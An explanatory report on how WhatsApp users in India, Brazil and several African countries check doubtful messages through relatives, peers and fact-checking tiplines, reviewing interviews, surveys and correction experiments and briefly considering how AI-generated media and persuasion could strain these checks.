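# Checking through family, friends and tiplines: can social verification withstand AI persuasion in India, Brazil and African countries?

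## How messages are checked in private messaging apps

Social verification means checking a doubtful message by asking people one knows, or a service that takes such questions, instead of relying on the platform to moderate it. It matters most on private messaging apps, where the company cannot read what users send. The largest is WhatsApp, which Meta bought in 2014 and which, by its own count, serves three billion people. In parts of the world, WhatsApp makes up nearly all of online life. Udupa and Wasserman (2025), introducing the collection *WhatsApp in the World*, cite research on African countries in which "WhatsApp is the internet and vice versa". They also describe church groups in Brazilian favelas where messages praising a presidential candidate arrived among the religious ones.

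### Groups, forwards and encryption

A WhatsApp user can write to one person or to a group. Messages appear in the order they arrive, not ranked by an algorithm, and a message in one group reaches another only if a member forwards it. The forwarded text, picture or voice note appears under the name of the person who forwarded it, without the name of whoever created it, so a stranger's claim looks as if it came from, say, the cousin who forwarded it.

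Most checking in private messaging apps happens out of public view. *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, combined surveys in India, Nigeria and Pakistan with 60 interviews in India and Nigeria. The interviews suggested that the average user talks in small private groups that leave no trace online. Interviewees also shared about 50 suspect forwarded messages, only a third of which linked to an outside page. The rest were mostly anonymous rumours, which are harder to debunk than a story with a source. Private groups can still be fairly large. In *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025) collected messages from groups in an Indian village, where the median group had 33 members.

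Encryption determines who can check a message. WhatsApp scrambles each message before it leaves the sender's phone. Its servers pass on the scrambled version, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* compares this to a lock for which only the sender and the recipient have the key. Group chats work the same way, except that every member can read the messages.

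*How can we combat online misinformation* (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022) describes fact-check labels as warnings that partly or fully cover disputed content. To place one, a platform has to read the post and recognise a claim that a fact-checker has already rated. WhatsApp's servers cannot read messages to compare them with a fact-checker's list, and encrypted copies of the same rumour sent to two people look like unrelated strings of characters. In principle, the phone could make the comparison before encrypting the message. WhatsApp rejects this approach, known as client-side scanning, on the grounds that it weakens privacy.

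The company can see which phone numbers belong to a group, as well as the group's name, description and picture, and it uses this information to ban groups it thinks are abusive. It also looks for accounts that seem automated, such as those sending a thousand messages a minute. The app labels a message "forwarded many times" once it has passed through a chain of five or more users, though a genuine flood warning can get this label as easily as a hoax.

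Users can still choose to show a message to someone outside the chat. For example, they can forward a rumour to a tipline, a messaging account that accepts doubtful messages and may reply with a fact-check. The tipline's staff can read the rumour because it was sent to them. Similarly, Meta receives what people send to Meta AI, the assistant built into the app, but their other personal messages stay encrypted.

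### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource setting is a place with little money, schooling, connectivity or professional fact-checking per person, often with a language that AI tools serve poorly. The term fits neighbourhoods and households better than whole countries. For example, Cetic.br's *TIC Domicílios 2025* (2025), a face-to-face survey of 24,535 people aged ten and over, found that 85% of Brazilians use the internet, but the share was 99% in the richest economic class and 74% in the poorest. Sending instant messages was the most common online activity in the survey, at 92% of internet users.

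People who are online can also have limited access. About 65% of Brazilian internet users go online only by phone, and in the poorest class 87% do. In the three months before the survey, 39% of phone owners had run out of mobile data at least once, and 16% of all owners could then use only some of their usual apps. Udupa and Wasserman note that mobile operators in several poorer countries exempt WhatsApp and Facebook from data charges. A person with no data left may well receive a rumour but be unable to open the newspaper page that refutes it.

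India is WhatsApp's largest market, with over 500 million users according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak (2026). Internet use there differs most sharply by age. Data For India (2026), drawing on a national government survey, reports that nearly all Indians in their late teens and twenties use the internet, compared with fewer than half of those in their fifties and fewer than a quarter of those over 60. Among people who own a mobile phone, the share with a smartphone ranges from 75.6% for rural women to 89.4% for urban men, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

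The numbers for Africa are lower and less certain. *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, puts internet use across the continent at 36%. National surveys of what people do on messaging apps tend to miss the poorest and least connected people. Reuters Institute's *Country and market data* (2026) warns that its samples in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent younger English speakers, and the survey included nobody over 50 in Kenya or Nigeria. In the Shorenstein Center paper's Nigerian sample, 82% were educated beyond high school. These respondents reported seeing 48% of false claims on messaging apps and 14% in newspapers or on television. But they also "remembered" false claims that the researchers had made up for the survey about as often as real ones, so these percentages are better read as impressions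 than as a record of exposure.

### Three defences and the chain behind them

Because the platform cannot judge a private message, its users and the people they ask have to check it. In peer correction, a neighbour, colleague or fellow churchgoer replies in the chat that a message is false. In family correction, a relative does this, often a younger person correcting an older one, probably because younger people use the internet more. Fact-checking organisations run most tiplines, which let anyone who has the number ask a professional about a message.

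Each of these defences depends on a chain of events. One of the debunked claims in the Shorenstein Center paper was that hot coconut water kills cancer cells. Suppose an aunt forwards it to the family group:

1. Someone has to doubt it.
2. That person has to check it, by searching, by asking a doctor, or by sending it to a tipline.
3. They have to speak up in front of the aunt.
4. She and the others have to believe them.
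5. The message then has to stop spreading, which means that the cousins who have already copied it to their own groups must stop too.

The chances of the steps in the chain multiply. The following probabilities are invented for illustration. If each of the five steps happened half of the time, all five would happen in one case out of 32, or about 3%. Larger groups make an objection more likely, since one objector is enough. In a group of 33, if each of the other 32 members independently had a 2% chance of doubting, checking and speaking up, there would be about a 48% chance that at least one did. But people in a group do not act independently, and the chance would be much lower if everyone waited for somebody else.

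Family checking and tiplines also fail at different points. In families, the obvious problem is that people are reluctant to speak up. In South Africa and Kenya, Udupa and Wasserman write, people regard it as impolite or disrespectful to correct a message from a relative or a member of their church. A tipline avoids this embarrassment because the question is private, and it also does the checking. But the answer goes only to the person who asked. Unless she posts it in the group, the relative who sent the message never sees it, and posting it brings back the same embarrassment. A tipline can do even less about a message that nobody doubts, because nobody will send it in.

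### Three forms of synthetic persuasion

Synthetic persuasion is the use of AI-made text, images, audio, video or conversation to change what people believe or do. Different forms strain different steps in checking a message.

Fabricated media are the best-known kind of deceptive message. Johansson and colleagues distinguish deepfakes, which are fully synthetic photos or videos, from cheapfakes, such as an edited image or a real one shown out of context. A cheapfake usually has an original, so a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, may show that a flood photo captioned "yesterday" is ten years old. This doesn't work for a generated picture, which has no original to find. A cloned voice may give the listener no reason to doubt it, and so no reason to check. Deepfakes can also make true corrections harder to believe. A politician caught on a genuine recording can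 call it AI, an advantage known as the liar's dividend, and a relative who says the recording is real then has to argue for it.

Mass-produced text is less striking and perhaps harder for tiplines to handle. A language model can write the coconut-water claim in two hundred ways, as a nurse's warning or a grandmother's recipe, in Hindi or Portuguese, for very little money. Tiplines save labour through claim matching, in which software recognises a new message as a version of one already checked and sends the existing answer. Each rewording may fail to match, and then a person has to check the claim again. Corrections also become less effective, because a correction may stop one wording in one group while the others keep circulating. Someone who sees three versions of the claim in three groups could reasonably take them for separate sources and doubt it less.

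When a user talks one-to-one with an AI, nobody needs to forward a message, so her relatives don't see the conversation and can't speak up. The AI answers her objections for as long as she likes. If she later repeats the conclusion to her family, she presents it as her own opinion and already has replies to the usual objections, so anyone who corrects her will find it harder to be believed.

The same kind of conversation can help people check messages when the AI's answers are accurate. In Brazil, the younger members of a family are more likely to have used AI. Cetic.br found that 32% of the country's internet users had used generative AI, including 55% of those aged 16 to 24 and 6% of those aged 60 or more.

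### How to read the evidence

Many experiments on misinformation report discernment, which is how much more a person believes true items than false ones. Suppose people rate headlines from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), and on average give true headlines a 6 and false ones a 4, so their discernment is 2. If a lesson on fake news lowers both ratings by one point, people believe false headlines less, but discernment is still 2 because they have become more suspicious of all the headlines. If the lesson lowers only the rating of false headlines, from 4 to 3.6, discernment rises to 2.4.

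Whether a gain of 0.4 is large depends on how much people's scores already differ. Researchers therefore divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the scores are. If discernment scores among people who had no lesson have an SD of 2, the effect is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD puts the average person who had the lesson above about 58% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the lesson had no effect. An effect of 0.5 SD would put them above about 69%. Researchers can use these figures to roughly compare studies that use different scales, but the figures do not measure how many people stopped forwarding messages.

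Studies of social verification use different designs, each of which captures only part of the process. Interviews can explain why people hold back from correcting an elder, and surveys can estimate how many say they hold back, but both rely on memory and on who agrees to answer. In a survey experiment, researchers show some participants a mock chat with a correction in it and others the same chat without one. Because participants are assigned at random, a difference in belief can be attributed to the correction. However, the relative in the mock chat is imaginary, so participants don't have to deal with her afterwards. Field experiments study people in everyday life. Researchers give randomly chosen people lessons, regular fact-checks or a few weeks with less WhatsApp, then measure the effects. These experiments cost more and take longer, and it can be hard to tell which part of a programme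 caused the effect.

Tipline records show real messages that real people doubted. For that reason they cannot reveal how many rumours went by without anyone doubting them.

The most direct evidence comes from private messages that users consent to share from their own chats, a method called data donation. Garimella and colleagues collected 1,391 viral messages from India, Indonesia and Colombia, along with the messages around them, and found only a handful of cases in which a group member challenged a false claim. This result is discouraging for peer correction, but the data were limited. The Indian donors were 31 Hindu men from a single village. The software excluded groups with fewer than six members, including many of the small family chats where a quiet correction seems most likely. It also could not capture corrections made in phone calls to relatives.

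Trials of AI persuasion measure people's opinions before and after they read AI-written text or talk with a model, and trials of AI fact-checking measure beliefs about particular claims in much the same way. Both kinds of trial can isolate the effect of the AI, but their participants have agreed to pay attention, unlike someone scrolling through dozens of unread messages. Their results also become outdated quickly, since a trial of a 2024 model may understate what a current one can do.

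## Interviews and surveys: who corrects whom, and why many stay silent

Two papers on family correction in India appear to draw on the same interviews. Between June and August 2020, the communication researcher Pranav Malhotra spoke over Zoom with 26 people in Delhi, aged 18 to 26, about false messages that older relatives had shared on WhatsApp. Malhotra found the interviewees through personal contacts. Most were students, and they came from middle- and upper-middle-class families. Malhotra and Pearce (2022), in *Facing Falsehoods*, examined how young people corrected their relatives. Malhotra (2023), in *Misinformation in WhatsApp Family Groups*, examined when they did so and when they kept quiet. If the interviewees are the same, the second paper adds detail but can't confirm the first.

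### Polite correction in Delhi

Many interviewees worried about izzat, an Indian idea of honour and reputation shared by the whole family. A young person who contradicts an elder threatens it, especially in front of others. The interviewees' extended-family groups had 30 to 100 members. Rahat (the names are pseudonyms) expected distant relatives to blame any disrespect on how his parents had raised him. When Udita's aunt and uncle shared something false, she asked their own daughter to correct them.

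Interviewees found it easier to correct close relatives. Neha could tell her mother, "You have to Google it at least!", and Nidhi said she didn't have to plan her words before correcting her grandmother. Vandana was "extremely careful of the words" she used with her extended family. Most interviewees who wanted to correct a distant relative looked for a way to do it without mentioning the mistake.

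One way to correct relatives was to cite a respected source. Simi, a lawyer, posted links to accurate articles in the family chat so she didn't have to write "you're wrong". After Virat's mother shared a false claim about a brand of hand sanitiser and COVID-19, he showed her a World Health Organization report and described the claim as a marketing strategy, playing down the word "scam" so that she wouldn't feel stupid. He said this convinced her.

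Other interviewees gave general advice. Sonam told her parents, "in a very sweet tone", that forwarded messages are not authentic. Udita preferred to raise the wider subject in casual conversation and slip the correction in, so that her parents would not think she was "coming at them directly". Interviewees used Udita's approach mostly for prejudiced messages, such as those blaming Muslims for spreading COVID-19, where they thought the underlying belief mattered more than the message.

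This politeness has drawbacks. General advice about forwards doesn't tell anyone that a particular message is false, and a conversation over dinner leaves the message in the group without a reply. Malhotra and Pearce did not test which strategies work, but earlier research they review suggests that corrections do better when they explain what is true. Simi's link may therefore be more persuasive, as well as more polite, than the flat denials some interviewees reserved for their parents.

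### Reasons for keeping quiet

The interviewees generally thought people should correct false messages, but said their friends rarely did. They also described many occasions when they had not corrected one themselves.

People often stayed silent because of the topic. Karan's uncle forwarded a message about Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's appeal for people to light candles in support of health workers. It said the candles would produce a beam of light that killed the coronavirus. Karan thought this was false but said nothing, because he saw it as a matter of politics and religion. Shubham would "definitely" correct a claim that masks are harmful, but not one about an invented historical event. When people decide this way, they challenge political falsehoods less than medical ones, even though invented history can also do harm, for example by stirring up hatred of a minority.

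Interviewees also expected their corrections to fail. When Vandana corrected her elders, they told her she was too young to understand, and she often stopped trying. Aditi feared that distant relatives would take offence and that her parents would hear about it. Others never had the chance to object because they missed the message among the many in the group or had stopped paying attention to the group. Raj, whose father's side had a group of nearly a hundred people, said he had never corrected elders because he was generally a silent member.

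Better checking skills would not remove most of these obstacles. In the Indian state of Bihar, even pupils trained to spot misinformation hesitated to correct their friends. Interviews with well-off young people in Delhi cannot show how correction works in a village, where a message might come from a landowner or local official. Caste and official position could matter there as much as age does in a Delhi family.

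### Volunteer checkers in southern Africa

For a chapter of *WhatsApp in the World*, Mare and Munoriyarwa spent twelve months in nine WhatsApp groups in Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe, watching people correct each other. They also interviewed 50 people about it, including 18 group administrators. The groups brought together football fans, churchgoers, former classmates, academics or journalists, and most had 256 members.

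Members of some of these groups often corrected each other openly. Several groups had a member everyone turned to with questions, often someone with journalistic skills and a good internet connection. When a doubtful message appeared, another member would ask "Is this true?" or, in a religious group, "Believers, is this source credible?" Some members passed on articles from professional fact-checkers. Most often, several people checked a claim together, each adding what they knew or could find. A Zimbabwean interviewee described members quickly pointing out that a video shared as a warning of a coming cyclone was from 2018.

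The volunteers rarely relied on fact-checking organisations such as Africa Check or ZimFact, and most of the members interviewed did not know such organisations existed. They compared claims with mainstream news, official statements and posts by people they trusted. Football fans, for instance, had lists of sports journalists whose transfer news they believed.

People spoke more freely when they had less to lose. Football fans and former classmates argued fairly openly, since falling out with a distant acquaintance matters little. Speaking up didn't guarantee being believed, and members of South African political groups have rejected corrections. Interviewees said they avoided confronting people in family and church groups. It was especially hard when the message came from an elderly or highly educated relative. Administrators who spread falsehoods were also hard to correct, because they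 could remove anyone who objected.

People often corrected an administrator by private message or phone rather than in front of the whole group. This spares her embarrassment and may persuade her to delete the post. If she doesn't, the other 254 members of a full group see only the false message.

In Zimbabwe, fear of state surveillance and reprisals also kept people quiet, so most users tended to ignore political falsehoods. Mare and Munoriyarwa did not see this in the Namibian or South African groups. Namibian members preferred to chide people gently rather than embarrass them publicly, which the researchers connect with respect and ubuntu, an African ethic of shared humanity.

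These groups were probably better at checking than most, because their administrators had agreed to let researchers in, members knew that someone was watching, and many groups included journalists, doctors or lawyers. None of the nine was a family group, so the chapter's evidence about families comes only from interviews. Mare and Munoriyarwa don't give the share of false messages that members challenged. Their account can therefore be accurate even though Garimella and colleagues found only a handful of challenges in donated chats.

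### Students who block relatives, and people who share just in case

In the same collection, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales report on focus groups with 38 students at four South African universities in August 2022. Most preferred to ignore false messages. A student in Cape Town said that older relatives answered corrections with "you're too young, you don't know anything", which is almost exactly what Vandana had heard in Delhi. But not all the students deferred to their elders. One at the University of the Free State said of false messages in a group, "If it's a lie, it's a lie", and thought the sender should be told.

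Two students at the University of KwaZulu-Natal had blocked relatives on WhatsApp. One had blocked her parents and other family members, and phoned them when she needed something. Blocking saves a student from reading or arguing about false messages, but her relatives lose someone who might have corrected them.

A correction can also miss the point if the sender never claimed the message was true. For *Motivations for Sharing Misinformation* (2021), Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and colleagues held twelve focus groups with 94 university students in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They showed the students false posts about plastic rice from China and radiation from mobile phones, then a false political story from each student's own country, and asked whether they would share them.

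Students who would share the health stories mostly wanted to warn people. A Zambian undergraduate argued that waiting to verify the rice story could kill people, while sharing it would harm no one if it was false. His argument already allows for the story being false, so anyone correcting him would also have to explain how a false warning does harm, for example by frightening people away from safe food.

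People more often shared political stories for fun. A graduate student in Zimbabwe said, "As long as it's a joke, I don't need to verify". Anyone who corrects him may look humourless, but the next person to receive the story might not know he meant it as a joke.

Some people say they share things they believe to be false. Madrid-Morales and colleagues cite an earlier survey that asked people whether they had ever shared political news online while believing it was invented. In Kenya, 29% said yes, compared with 25% in South Africa and 18% in Nigeria. The question didn't distinguish between sharing a story to deceive people, to laugh at it or to warn friends about it.

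### What Brazilians say they would do

*Dysfunctional Information Sharing on WhatsApp and Facebook* (Rossini, Stromer-Galley and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of 1,615 Brazilian internet users. Seeing someone else corrected, being corrected and correcting someone were all more likely on WhatsApp than on Facebook. Nearly a quarter of respondents said they had shared misinformation on these platforms.

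Rossini and colleagues suggest that people feel safer correcting others on WhatsApp than on Facebook because they have closer ties on WhatsApp. On Facebook, hundreds of acquaintances may be watching, and one Delhi interviewee said that arguments there turn into a "slugfest" very fast. This is compatible with the silence in southern African family groups, because a family chat can feel safer than Facebook and still be harder to speak up in than a group of football fans. Family members also differ in how close they are, and in Delhi the hardest people to correct were distant relatives, whom the interviewees had to respect but did not know well.

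Some people belong to WhatsApp groups with no friends or relatives who could tell them that a message is false. Kalogeropoulos and Rossini (2025), in *Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation*, analysed two nationally representative surveys in Brazil. People who belonged to groups without personal ties reported more exposure to misinformation, and they believed and shared more of it. The groups may not be the cause, since people who already like such material may seek them out.

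For *Dynamics of social corrections to peers sharing COVID-19 misinformation on WhatsApp*, Vijaykumar, Rogerson and colleagues (2021) asked 726 Brazilian WhatsApp users what they would do if they found that a forwarded message they had just received contained false information about COVID-19. Respondents rated ten possible reactions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Facebook (now Meta) funded the survey, which ran in May and June 2020.

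The researchers sorted the reactions into three kinds and averaged the ratings:

| Reaction | Average rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Correcting the sender | 3.90 |
| Correcting in front of the group | 3.73 |
| Doing nothing, or waiting | 2.22 |

These ratings suggest that many people are willing to speak up, but the question made it easy to say so. It told respondents that the message was false, so they didn't have to go through the first two steps of the chain, doubting and checking. It also didn't identify the sender, so a respondent could imagine correcting a friend instead of a grandfather. The sample was also not representative, as 55% of respondents had a university degree.

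More recent figures show less interest in checking. Cetic.br's *ICT Panel* (2025) asked Brazilian internet users aged 16 and over how they find and verify information. *No Brasil, 30% não estão preocupados com a verificação de informações* (Braun and Harkin, 2026) reports that the survey had 5,250 respondents and that 30% of users were not concerned with verifying information. Someone who rarely checks anything could honestly tell Vijaykumar and colleagues that she would correct a message she knew to be false, but she would seldom know that a message was false.

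### Age, gender and rank

The regions are difficult to compare on age because researchers asked different questions. In Delhi and South Africa, they asked young people about older relatives. In Brazil, Vijaykumar and colleagues asked people about correcting whoever had sent the message, and their younger group included everyone from 18 to 54. This group was slightly more passive than people aged 55 and over (ratings of 2.33 and 2.12, a difference of 0.25 SD). The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for other factors, such as how serious people thought COVID-19 was. One of the three statements used to measure passivity was about informing the sender after a while, so the ratings do not measure silence alone.

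The Brazilian result therefore doesn't show whether young Brazilians defer to their elders more or less than young Indians do. To find out, researchers could ask people in each country about the same false message from the same kind of relative.

The clearest numbers on gender also come from Brazil, where men were slightly more willing than women to correct someone in front of the group, with ratings of 3.79 and 3.65. This gap of 0.15 SD remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income and other factors. Women were just as willing as men to correct the sender privately, which suggests that the audience puts them off. Vijaykumar and colleagues suggest that women may expect the group to judge them badly, but did not test this.

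The evidence from the other regions is thinner. Mare and Munoriyarwa found that men dominated most of the football and academic groups, and that women were visible only occasionally, and only in the religious and alumni groups. The Delhi studies interviewed equal numbers of men and women, and both described holding back, but the two papers explain the interviewees' choices mainly by closeness, topic and respect.

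*Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries*, the Shorenstein Center paper, draws on interviews in Nigeria and India. Most interviewees would correct only close friends and felt it was not "their place" to correct anyone else. Some Nigerians said their culture discourages correcting people who are older or of higher social status. A young employee might then have to stay silent about a false message from a manager her own age.

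Expertise can partly make up for low rank in the family. In Delhi, Pradhyuman was more willing to correct false claims about court cases because he was a lawyer, and Vidhi spoke up about mental health because she had studied psychology. Their training gave them a reason to speak beyond disagreeing with an elder. Families without a lawyer or a doctor have fewer people who can speak up this way, and such families are probably more common in low-resource settings.

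Most of these samples underrepresent the people about whom the least is known. In the Shorenstein Center's surveys in India, Nigeria and Pakistan, about 70% of respondents were men and at least 85% lived in cities. The African focus groups consisted of university students. These studies therefore provide little evidence about what happens when, for example, a rural woman with a basic phone doubts a message from her brother-in-law.

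### What people's own accounts leave out

People seem to check less often than they say. Nearly all the Shorenstein Center's interviewees said they were willing to verify a suspicious message before forwarding it, but only a few had more to say when interviewers asked how often they did so and asked for a recent example. The researchers identified four people who routinely corrected others on WhatsApp: two journalists, a librarian and a retired professor. That is a small number, especially since half of the 60 interviewees came from a list of journalists and fact-checkers.

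Interviewees may also exaggerate to make a good impression. Malhotra notes that when the young people in Delhi said their friends rarely made corrections, they may have wanted to present their own as unusual.

Even honest survey answers can be misleading, because someone who has corrected one message counts as a person who corrects. In a hypothetical group of 33 people, each member corrects one false message a year, and the group receives two false messages a day. All 33 could truthfully say they had corrected someone in the past year, but together they would have corrected at most 33 of 730 false messages, leaving more than 95% unchallenged. Researchers can therefore find many correctors when they survey people but few corrections when they read the chats.

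A correction may also be wrong. Researchers who ask people whether they have corrected someone usually cannot check who was right. A man who believes that hot drinks prevent COVID-19 could tell his niece she is wrong to doubt it and sincerely report this as a correction.

Vijaykumar and colleagues hoped that such mistakes would be rare, because people who believed more false claims about COVID-19 were somewhat more likely to stay passive. But their analysis found no significant link between believing false claims and being willing to correct either the sender or the group. Few respondents believed the claims strongly, though, so the survey is a weak test of that link.

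Asking a relative can make things worse if the relative has heard the same rumour. In another chapter of *WhatsApp in the World*, Sinha describes a family who stopped for directions on their way to a temple in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and offered chocolates to some children. Videos about child kidnappers had been spreading on WhatsApp, and an elderly woman who saw the family became suspicious and contacted her son. The alarm spread, and in the next village a mob attacked the family and killed a 65-year-old woman. Sinha found news reports of 54 cases in 2017 and 2018 in which rumours of child abduction led to mob violence in India.

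The accounts from families are also one-sided, because the researchers in Delhi and the African universities spoke to young people. Students in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa told Madrid-Morales and colleagues that older people spread false messages because they trusted too easily. But Wasserman and Madrid-Morales point out that older adults in the region tend to blame the young, and that evidence on which group is more vulnerable is patchy. Interviews with parents and grandparents might turn up plenty of cases of older relatives correcting younger ones.

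Most of these interviews and surveys took place between 2019 and 2022, before convincing AI-made video and audio became cheap to make. Many of the students who spoke to Madrid-Morales and colleagues judged posts by signs such as poor editing, odd page layouts and excessive punctuation. The Zimbabwean group recognised its cyclone video because the footage was old. An AI-made message can be well written, and a newly generated video has no earlier version for anyone to remember. People who rely on these signs may not doubt such a message, even if they are willing to correct their relatives.

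## Survey experiments: what a correction from another user does to belief

A correction in a chat works only if the other members believe it. Researchers test whether people do in survey experiments that use mock chats or social media posts. The two most relevant experiments for India and Brazil appear to disagree. In one, even a brief expression of doubt substantially reduced belief in the message, while in the other, most of the effects were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

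### Two experiments, two answers

*"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!"* (Badrinathan and Chauchard, 2023) reports an experiment with about 5,100 people in India. According to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, the researchers recruited Hindi speakers through Facebook and showed them screenshots of nine WhatsApp conversations. In each, an unknown user made a claim about a subject such as politics, health or sport. A second user replied with a plain "thank you", a short expression of doubt, or a rebuttal that cited a source such as the Times of India or the fact-checking site Alt News.

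People who saw a correction believed the claims less than people who saw only the "thank you". This was true even of beliefs rooted in group identities, and party loyalty did not consistently weaken the effect. Citing a source helped in only a minority of cases, and only slightly. In an article for ThePrint, *Fake news is here to stay. But it can be countered easily*, the two researchers wrote that in the June 2019 experiment, an unsourced "I don't think that's true, bro" worked about as well as a correction based on credible fact-checking.

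Badrinathan also worked on the second experiment, which had much weaker results. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, surveyed 1,000 people each in Brazil, India and the UK in March 2021. Everyone saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw the posts without comments. A second group saw four of the false posts with a short comment from a user saying the claim was wrong. For a third group, the comment also included a link to a news organisation's fact-check, showing its headline and source.

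Participants rated how accurate each claim was, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very), and how likely they would be to share the post, also from 0 to 3. Compared with the group that saw no comments, the average ratings of false posts changed as follows:

| Country | Type of correction | Change in perceived accuracy | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Comment only | −0.08 | −0.07 |
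| India | Comment with link | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Brazil | Comment only | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Brazil | Comment with link | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| UK | Comment only | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| UK | Comment with link | −0.07 | −0.04 |

A drop of 0.16 would result if 16 people in 100 moved down one step, say from "somewhat accurate" to "not very accurate", and the other 84 didn't change their minds. Only the two Indian results for comments with a link were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce them.

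Even these two results depend on how the researchers analysed the data. When Altay and colleagues left out people who had failed an attention check before seeing the posts, the Indian result for comments alone was significant, but the result for comments with a link no longer was. With another common statistical method, three of the Brazilian results became significant too. The effect sizes hardly changed in either case. Across the three countries, including a link added 0.05 points to the effect on perceived accuracy, which could easily be chance.

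### Why the results differ

Altay and colleagues' experiment, with about 335 people in each Indian group, was too small to measure such effects precisely. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.14 points for the effect of a comment alone on perceived accuracy in India, so the true effect could be anything from a drop of 0.22 to a rise of 0.06. Badrinathan and Chauchard had about five times as many Indian participants, which makes a modest effect easier to detect.

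Larger experiments in Europe suggest that effects of this size are real. Between July 2022 and February 2023, researchers showed 6,621 people in the UK, Italy and Germany false posts on subjects including health, climate change and migration. Each person rated some posts with corrections and some without, so the researchers could compare ratings from the same person. They tested three kinds of correction in each country, and eight of the nine results were significant, with drops in perceived accuracy of 0.10 to 0.16 on a four-point scale. These drops are close to what Altay and colleagues found in India and Brazil, but their margin of error is only about 0.04 or 0.05.

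Sample size can therefore explain why one team found clear effects and the other mostly did not, but we can't tell from it whether corrections worked better in Badrinathan and Chauchard's mock chats. Whether an effect is "substantial" or "small" is also partly a matter of judgement. In India, a comment with a link reduced average belief in the false posts by about 11%, which some researchers might call substantial.

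Who made the correction probably doesn't explain the gap, because participants in both experiments read corrections from strangers. But trust in strangers varies by country. In Altay and colleagues' survey, Indians rated their trust in ordinary people for information about COVID-19 at an average of 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.4 in the UK and 1.3 in Brazil. This higher trust might make a stranger's correction more persuasive in India, but it would do the same for a stranger's rumour. In all three countries, people who trusted ordinary people more were more likely to believe the false posts.

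People's existing beliefs probably explain some of the difference between countries, because a correction can't lower belief in a claim that someone already thinks is false. Based on the published percentages, the average rating of the false posts without corrections was about 0.85 in the UK and 1.5 in India. A comment with a link lowered the rating by 0.07 in the UK and 0.16 in India, but the proportional drops were closer, at 8% and 11%. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

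Existing beliefs might also explain part of the gap between the two Indian results. Badrinathan and Chauchard reported in ThePrint that about three-quarters of an online sample of over 5,000 Facebook users believed that drinking cow urine helps the immune system, so a correction had plenty of room to reduce belief. But the two experiments used different claims, so it isn't possible to tell from the data whether existing beliefs contributed to the gap.

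The two experiments also used different comparison groups. In Badrinathan and Chauchard's experiment, the comparison group saw a second user thank the first one for the rumour. That reply could make the rumour more believable, and so make a correction look more effective than it would compared with no reply. Altay and colleagues' comparison group saw no replies. To find out how much this matters, researchers would need to show some people the rumour with a thank-you, some with a correction and some with no reply.

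We also cannot tell whether corrections work better in a chat than under a public post. The Indian participants in 2019 were Hindi speakers who read WhatsApp chats about many subjects. Those in 2021 read English Facebook posts about a pandemic, and 292 of the 1,000 failed at least one attention check, compared with 75 in Brazil and 90 in the UK. Any of these differences could have changed the results. Researchers could isolate the effect of the format by showing the same rumour and correction to some people as a chat and to others as a post.

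Both teams relied on what people said they believed, so self-reporting alone doesn't explain the gap. But it might make both sets of results differ from everyday life. Altay and colleagues point out that asking people about accuracy makes them think about it, which they may seldom do while scrolling.

### Corrections that quote scripture

The subject of a rumour can affect how well a correction works, even when the chat looks the same. Chauchard and Badrinathan (2025), in *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation*, showed 1,600 Hindu adults in India two mock WhatsApp conversations, one about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory and one about a false medical claim. More than three-quarters of participants already thought COVID-19 was a Chinese biological weapon, and about 65% thought homeopathy could cure it.

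One group saw a plain correction, in which a second user said only that the claim was wrong. For another group, the second user also posted a verse from the Bhagavad Gita or the Mahabharata, two ancient Hindu texts, about telling the truth or not slandering others. Two more groups saw the verse along with a reminder to verify messages before posting them. One of these groups saw a chat whose name identified it as Hindu, and the other saw a chat whose name linked it to the BJP, India's ruling party. A comparison group read a chat about a neutral topic, such as wildlife or sport.

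Participants then judged six headlines on each subject, some true and some false. All four corrections helped with conspiracy theories. The verse without a group name had the largest effect, making people about 16% less vulnerable to misinformation than the comparison group. It was also the only correction that was clearly better than the plain one. For medical claims, neither the plain correction nor the verse alone had a detectable effect. The two versions with a group name and a reminder had a detectable effect, but they were not significantly better than the plain correction.

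Chauchard and Badrinathan suggest that conspiracy theories about the pandemic were easier to correct because they were new. Families have passed down home remedies for generations, and someone who rejects them may fear disapproval. The experiment did not test this explanation. In the European experiments, by contrast, the effect of a correction varied little from topic to topic.

The religious corrections also improved people's judgement of conspiracy headlines that nobody had corrected. The plain correction did not, and Altay and colleagues found no such benefit from short comments either. This wider effect matters in family groups, because relatives can correct only a few of the false messages that arrive. If a correction affects only one claim, the person corrected may still believe a slightly different rumour the next day.

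These results call for caution for several reasons. The verses didn't work better on more religious people, although the researchers had expected them to. Some of the effects were no longer significant when the outcome was discernment instead of the number of correct answers. On conspiracy theories about Muslims, which can lead to violence, the religious corrections did no better than the plain one. An earlier draft, *Religious Messaging Against Covid-19 Misinformation*, adds that participants wrote a brief paragraph about each chat before judging the headlines, which takes more thought than most people give a message in a busy group.

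The researchers were also more interested in what people would say than in what they privately believed. Someone who still believes in a miracle cure but now thinks her group would disapprove might give the right answer in a survey. She might also stop forwarding messages about the cure, which would protect others in the group even though she hadn't changed her mind.

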